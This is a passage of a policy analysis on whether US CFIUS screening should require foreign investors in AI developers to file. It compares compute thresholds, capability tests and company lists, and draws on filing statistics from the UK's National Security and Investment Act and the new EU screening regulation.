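The usual way to single out frontier models is by the number of operations used in training. A developer can calculate this figure before it signs a deal, without asking the government to judge its model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using such thresholds as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification requirements and closer study. It also warned that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. A CFIUS declaration is this kind of filter because it starts an assessment without deciding the outcome.

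The most familiar threshold is the 10²⁶ training operations that BIS used in ECCN 4E091. A rule that relied on it could miss one of the best models in the world. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

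For regulation in general, Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), recalled that the company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might bring more of its models than theirs under regulation.

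For CFIUS, though, the disclosure undermines the threshold less than it seems to. The filing test applies to the company, so a single model above the threshold would require Anthropic's foreign investors to file. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, the old threshold would still have covered Anthropic, but it would miss a developer that trained equally capable models efficiently and never attempted a larger one.

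A lower threshold would help for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. Congress rarely amends a statute that quickly, so it would have to let an agency set the threshold.

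The biggest developers keep using more computing power, so a fixed threshold also catches more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, warned that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. The growth would burden CFIUS less than an agency that has to examine every model, because a few companies make many of the models and a deal needs only one filing. A regulator could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year.

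A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too low for developers that spend heavily and too high for efficient ones. It also misses promising laboratories before their first large training run, when a foreign investor can buy in most cheaply.

### A capability test

A test of what models can do would address the reason for concern more directly. When Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, officials were worried about hacking, and they could see that the models were good at it without counting training operations.

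Measuring ability consistently is harder. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within months or years, because those models get nearly everything right. They propose a statistical method that combines many benchmarks to place models on a single scale, even if the models took different tests. An agency could set a score on such a scale as the filing threshold and keep using it as individual tests went out of date. But a general score could hide the specific abilities that matter to CFIUS, since a model of middling overall ability might be unusually good at designing pathogens.

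Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it, alongside other measurements, to set limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer knows a model's pretraining loss before releasing it, which would suit a filing rule. Kaplan warns, however, that the figure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore pose quite different risks.

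Any capability test would create timing problems. CFIUS rules fix a technology's status when the parties sign, and at that point a developer may have an untested model halfway through training. Investors would need a rule on who runs the tests, which version counts and what happens if the score rises before closing. Counting the computing used in training raises some of the same questions, but a developer can predict that figure from its training plan.

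### A list of companies

The government could avoid measurement by naming the developers whose foreign investors must file. An investor could then be certain whether a developer was covered by checking the list on the day of signing, and the Treasury could limit the list to what its staff can handle. Very few companies train the most capable models, so a list of 10 or 20 might address most of the present concern.

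A list would go out of date whenever a well-known researcher left a large company to start a new one. It would also give officials a way to reward and punish developers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, has already talked about export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line, and a developer that displeased the government might be the only one in its field whose investors had to wait 30 days. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an automatic expiry date would reduce that danger, but they would also make the list slower to update.

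For frontier developers, a list updated every few months is probably the most workable of these options, with a computing threshold to suggest who belongs on it. Only a broad definition of AI would cover small laboratories, because a ten-person company hasn't used enough computing power to cross a threshold, may have no model to test, and is unlikely to be on a list.

### What would it cost start-ups and their allied investors?

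A filing duty would burden a start-up much more than a frontier developer. Suppose the legal work on a declaration costs $50,000. That is 2.5 percent of a $2 million investment and 0.0005 percent of a $10 billion one. A start-up with two months' cash left may also be unable to wait 30 days for one investor.

A minimum deal size would help protect start-ups, but it would exempt the small early stakes that CFIUS is least likely to find for itself. The outbound programme sets its minimum very low. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the October proposal applies to investments above $50,000. Limiting the duty to investors from rival states would protect start-ups better, because most would never have such an investor, though they would still need to find out who was behind each foreign fund that offered them money.

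The same limit would also remove most of the worry about allied capital. A worldwide duty, like the one 4E091 would have created on a literal reading, would treat a Japanese insurer much like a Chinese state fund and fit poorly with a policy of welcoming allied money. Supporters of a wide duty can reply that allied investors may qualify for exemptions or, from 2027, a faster review. But few investors use the present exemptions, and those who qualified for the faster process would still be reviewed.

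Some investors from allied countries would give up their board seats to avoid filing. A small laboratory might then lose the advice of an experienced foreign investor who posed no danger, and foreign investment figures would not show that loss.

### Could CFIUS cope?

If a broad definition of AI brought in another 1,000 filings a year from investors of every nationality, CFIUS would receive nearly four times the 347 filings it received in 2025. The 1,000 is hypothetical, but it is only a tenth of the number of deals that Heifetz and Grotto estimate the committee can already review. Staff would spend most of their time clearing harmless deals and have less time to search for unreported ones.

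A filing duty limited to investors from rival states would create much less work for the committee. Chinese investors made 38 filings in 2025, counting refilings. Even if the new duty tripled that number, the committee's total would rise by about a fifth. Many Chinese investors would probably drop an AI deal once they had to report it, which would reduce the work further and suit the duty's supporters.

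### Does the First Amendment stand in the way?

The First Amendment's protection of free speech could limit how the government regulates model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to the export licensing rules of the time, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that whether it protects weights is unsettled. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but weights are produced by a training process and no person can read them in any ordinary sense.

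Vagle argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. When courts have allowed officials to license speech, as in film censorship, they have required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Export licensing was not designed to provide either. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would have the best First Amendment claim, because a licence requirement would stop it from communicating with the public.

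Among the CFIUS reforms, this objection applies mainly to relisting, and its strength there depends on how the new entry is drafted. ECCN 4E091 did not control published weights, so a similar entry would restrict only private transfers. The other reforms regulate the purchase of shares and board seats, so a developer could still publish freely while CFIUS reviewed its new investor.

### Is voluntary filing enough?

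Leaving the law as it is would be defensible. CFIUS can already review a board or observer seat at any large consumer AI company, and frontier developers can screen investors themselves, as Anthropic did when it ruled out Saudi buyers. No rival state is publicly known to have obtained a frontier model's secrets through a minority investment.

The case for voluntary filing is convincing for a Canadian pension fund but weak for a Chinese venture fund. Investors who expect refusal are less likely to file than those who expect clearance, so officials are least likely to see the deals they most want to review. The absence of public cases is not very reassuring either, because CFIUS discloses so little.

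### Three deals compared

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $1 trillion and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It holds sensitive data on millions of users and makes nothing on a control list. A private French fund pays $10 billion for 1 percent of the company and a board seat. A Gulf sovereign fund pays the same for another 1 percent but gets no board seat, technical information or say in decisions.

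In the third deal, a Chinese venture fund pays $2 million for an observer seat and 4 percent of a ten-person American laboratory. The laboratory has trained only small models and has no public product, no sensitive data and no federal funding. In the table, the French fund is assumed to have no exemption.

| Rule | French fund with a board seat | Gulf sovereign fund with no special rights | Chinese fund's small early stake |
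|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | CFIUS can review; no duty to file | CFIUS cannot review | CFIUS cannot review |
| Weights relisted above 10²⁶ operations | Must file if the licence requirement is worldwide | Missed | Missed; the laboratory has no covered weights |
| AI added to the definition of critical technology, filing test unchanged | CFIUS can review; no duty to file | Missed | CFIUS can review if the definition is broad; no duty to file |
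| AI added, and filing required without a licence test | Must file | Missed | Must file if the definition is broad |
| National Security Commission's duty for rival-state investors | No new duty | Missed | Must file, if the law also gives CFIUS power over the laboratory |
| America First Investment Policy | No new duty; perhaps a faster review | Missed, and officially welcome | No duty to file; officials can act only if they have power over the deal and find it |
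| ITIF's 2026 recommendations | No new duty; perhaps on the white list | Missed | CFIUS could review; no filing duty specified |

None of the proposals would cover the Gulf fund's stake. They change which technologies or investors trigger a filing, but CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a small stake that carries no rights, however sensitive the company. If a Chinese fund bought the same passive stake, only ITIF's plan to cover Chinese investments in general might apply.

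Congress would have to change the definition of a covered investment to include the sovereign fund's stake, for example by covering any purchase above $1 billion by a foreign government in a listed AI developer. A lighter rule would require the fund to notify the Treasury without waiting for a review, much as some American investors in China must do now. Officials would at least learn the terms and could check whether the stake was as passive as described in the contract. The October outbound proposal exempts many purely financial investments, including stock purchases, so the Treasury seems to regard investment without access as a minor risk whether the money is entering or leaving the country.

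## What happened where the law names AI directly?

Since January 2022, Britain has had the kind of filing duty some American reformers want. Anyone buying a large enough stake in certain British AI companies must notify the government first, even if the company makes nothing on an export control list. The European Union adopted a rule on AI deals in June 2026, but it will not apply until 2028.

### How the British duty works

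The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government if the target company is active in one of 17 sensitive sectors, such as defence, energy or quantum technology. Slaughter and May's *How Does the NSIA Affect AI?* (2023) explains that AI is on the list because the government thinks people could use it to cause harm. After an initial check, the government either clears a deal or "calls it in" for a full review.

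The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021) defines AI as "technology enabling the programming or training of a device or software" to perceive its surroundings through data, interpret the data in a way meant to approximate abilities such as reasoning or planning, and then recommend, predict or decide something. Taken alone, this definition would cover nearly as much software as the general American one.

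The regulations narrow it by purpose. A company is in the AI sector only if it researches AI, or develops or produces something that uses AI, for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

The sector covers AI built for these purposes regardless of how capable it is, which makes it an awkward fit for frontier developers. A model that drafts letters and answers legal questions does not obviously serve any of these purposes, though its developer would enter the sector by building a version that finds flaws in customers' software. A small firm whose cameras count vehicles in a car park is already in the sector on a literal reading, because its cameras identify objects.

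Under sections 6 and 8 of the Act, a buyer must notify when its shares or votes rise above 25 percent, again when they rise above 50 percent, and again when they reach 75 percent. It must also notify if it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution by itself. British and foreign buyers have the same duty.

The parties cannot close until the UK government clears the deal. If they close without clearance, the deal is void, and they risk a fine of up to £10 million or 5 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The American filing duty holds up closing for 30 days at most.

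The government can still call in a purchase below the 25 percent threshold if it gives the investor "material influence" over the company's policy. It can also call in purchases of assets, including intellectual property. It generally has up to five years after closing to do so.

### How many AI deals did it bring in?

The latest annual report, for the year to 31 March 2026, lists 1,324 notifications, 60 call-ins, eight deals allowed with conditions and one blocked, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The table adds the two earlier years from the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) and AI's share of call-ins from Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026).

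| Year to 31 March | Notifications | Deals called in | Call-ins involving AI | Conditions, blocks or orders to unwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 906 | 41 | 15% (about 6) | 5 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 56 | 21% (about 12) | 17 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 60 | 7% (about 4) | 9 |

AI accounts for a modest part of Britain's notifications, so critics of naming AI in the law can't blame it for most of them. It was the fifth most common sector for mandatory notifications in 2022-23 but dropped out of the top five in the next two years, according to Mondaq's *The Year in Review*. In 2025-26, the third most common sector appeared in 20 percent of the 1,324 notifications, so AI can't have appeared in more than about 265 and probably appeared in far fewer. Defence appeared in 58 percent.

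Officials took a close interest in AI deals in 2024-25. AI appeared in 21 percent of that year's call-ins but in no more than 19 percent of notifications. Most of those reviews seem to have ended well for the investors, since AI appeared in about ten of the 35 full reviews that closed without conditions, a count that includes four abandoned deals. Final orders impose conditions on a deal or stop it. Between one and five of the 17 issued in 2024-25 involved AI, and none of the nine issued in 2025-26 did.

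These counts need some care because one deal can belong to several sectors. The takeover of a drone maker might count under both defence and AI, even if the government called it in only because of the defence work. The figures also leave out buyers who never made an offer because they expected a refusal.

RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* counts only one deal that the British government blocked in 2025-26, and it had nothing to do with AI. A planned joint venture with a Chinese company, Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology, would have taken over assets from Versarien, a British advanced materials company. The case shows that the British power over assets extends to joint ventures, which can let a foreign company obtain technology without buying a share in the company that developed it.

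### Does naming a sector make buyers report?

Not all buyers notify the government when they are required to. In 2025-26, the government found 42 possible cases of buyers completing a deal without the required approval. It fined none of the buyers and asked only for assurances that they would not do it again. White & Case found that the government had never fined anyone for failing to notify.

Officials also learned of some of the hardest cases late. According to Baker McKenzie, more than half of the nine final orders in 2025-26 concerned deals that the parties never notified or notified only after closing. The government found six of the year's 60 called-in deals by monitoring the market. Naming a sector gives officials far more notice than CFIUS gets, but Britain still needs a team to look for unreported deals.

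Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports that 10 percent of voluntary notifications led to a full review, compared with 4 percent of mandatory ones. It suggests that parties often volunteer when they see some risk of a national security concern. This gives some support to voluntary filing, but investors who expected a refusal may not have filed at all.

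### The complaint about ordinary software

In July 2025, the government proposed its first changes to the sector definitions since they took effect. The AI definition would no longer cover companies that only use off-the-shelf AI internally. It would add some developers, including those whose work creates or improves AI capabilities or speeds up computation. This addition would fit frontier laboratories much better than the three existing purposes do.

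The consultation drew 41 responses, 25 of which addressed AI. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) records broad support, but also complaints that the new definition was still too wide and would catch routine, low-risk business. Some respondents wanted a computing threshold. Others wanted to exempt companies that license another firm's AI without developing it further, and to ignore minor technical changes to a system. Some suggested limiting the part on testing to sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of frontier models.

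The government accepted much of this in March 2026. It said it would limit the main part of the definition to companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, which would exclude most companies that only use them. It would also exclude licensed third-party AI and some routine modifications and testing. It did not announce a computing threshold. The government rejected a minimum size for data centres because it might exclude small but critical sites, and a computing threshold could similarly exclude a small but promising laboratory.

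"Create or modify" is still a broad test, since a company that fine-tunes a published model to sort insurance claims has modified an AI system. Whether the company's buyer must notify will depend on how the government drafts the exclusion for routine modifications.

The overall effect on filings may be small. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the government estimated its proposals across all sectors would result in between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year. The government made that estimate before it narrowed the AI definition further, but even a large cut in AI filings would not reduce defence filings.

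None of these changes appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. On 28 September, RUSI said they still needed secondary legislation. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham's government, which took office in July, is moving the screening unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department, which may affect how readily it intervenes.

Britain therefore still uses a definition of AI from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Naming AI as a sector has given British investors a far more stable rule than ECCN 4E091, but that rule is now out of date.

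### What the European Union requires

The EU's new regulation on screening foreign investment entered into force on 16 July 2026. Member states have until 17 January 2028 to change their laws to comply, according to Paul Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). From then on, every member state must review certain foreign investments, including some in AI, before they close.

Gao (2026), in *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the AI part of the EU's common list as limited to specific applications. That is closer to Britain's approach than to a rule covering any company that makes AI software. Member states may cover more AI than the list does, so an AI laboratory could fall outside the EU minimum but still be covered by its own country's law.

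The EU's screening list covers companies that work with dual-use items subject to export controls, and it separately names advanced technologies such as semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Rise of the New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). Americans tend to treat these two methods as alternatives. If an EU agency dropped an AI product from the export control list, a foreign investor in its maker might still need approval because the screening list names AI separately.

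The regulation also covers foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary inside the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). Each country still makes its own screening decisions. All must be able to call in un-notified deals for at least 15 months after closing, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026).

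The common minimum, much like CFIUS review, does not generally apply to new businesses that foreign investors set up themselves. A Chinese company could open an AI laboratory in Munich and hire local researchers without falling under the minimum, though Germany could choose to screen such projects.

National rules on minority stakes vary. Ge Wenting, a lawyer whom Gao interviewed, warned Chinese investors that many countries set very low shareholding thresholds, and that a board seat or a veto can trigger a mandatory filing. Such rules are closer to the American concept of a covered investment than to Britain's 25 percent test.

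### Would it work in the United States?

A British-style rule would miss every publicly known foreign stake in OpenAI and Anthropic. SoftBank, which has the largest of these stakes, expected to hold about 13 percent of OpenAI, roughly half the British threshold. The next table compares the two systems, assuming that the companies make nothing on a control list, that the large developer holds sensitive user data, and that the small laboratory has no public product but works on AI for cyber security.

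| Deal | If the company is British | If the company is American |
|---|---|---|
| Private French fund buys 1% of a large developer, with a board seat | No duty; the government can call it in only if the fund gains material influence | No duty; CFIUS can review |
| Chinese venture fund buys 4% of a ten-person laboratory, with an observer seat | No duty; the government can call it in only if the fund gains material influence | No duty; CFIUS cannot review |
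| Private foreign fund buys 30% of the same laboratory | Must notify | No duty; CFIUS can review if the stake gives control |
| Domestic company buys the whole laboratory | Must notify | CFIUS has no power over the deal |

The British rule is most effective for large stakes in small companies. A foreign fund that bought 30 percent of a young cyber security laboratory would have to notify the government even if the laboratory had sold nothing and no agency had put its work on a control list. The rule is least effective for small stakes that carry access, such as the Chinese fund's 4 percent stake with an observer seat.

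American law already has a better test for such stakes, because it is based on the rights the investor gets. If Congress named AI as a ground for filing, kept that test, and made the laboratory a TID US business, both funds in the table that have seats would have to file. Britain has not tried this combination, so its experience can't show how many filings would result.

About 72 percent of the notifications Britain accepted in 2025-26 involved a buyer with British links, which leaves about 370 with only foreign buyers. That is slightly more than the 347 filings CFIUS received in 2025, although the American economy is roughly eight times as large. If foreign buyers resemble the rest, at most a fifth of those 370 notifications involved AI. By a very rough estimate, Britain would then receive up to about 75 foreign AI filings a year, and an American system of the same size relative to its economy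 would receive up to about 600.

The true figure could be lower, because AI probably accounts for well under a fifth of British notifications. It could also be higher, because AI is a bigger part of the American economy and a rule based on rights would cover many small stakes. Britain also offers no direct evidence on frontier developers. The best-known one with British roots, Google DeepMind, has belonged to an American company since 2014, so outside investors can't buy shares in it directly.

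Britain's figures are also relevant to the proposal to require filings only from investors from rival states. Buyers with Chinese links appeared in 2 percent of the notifications accepted in 2025-26, but in 30 percent of call-ins and three of the nine final orders. A duty limited to them would have produced fewer than 30 filings and covered about 18 of the deals that officials called in. It would have missed the deals behind the other six final orders. Some of those may have involved only British buyers, and CFIUS can't review the equivalent domestic deals in America, but two of the nine orders involved German buyers and two involved American ones.
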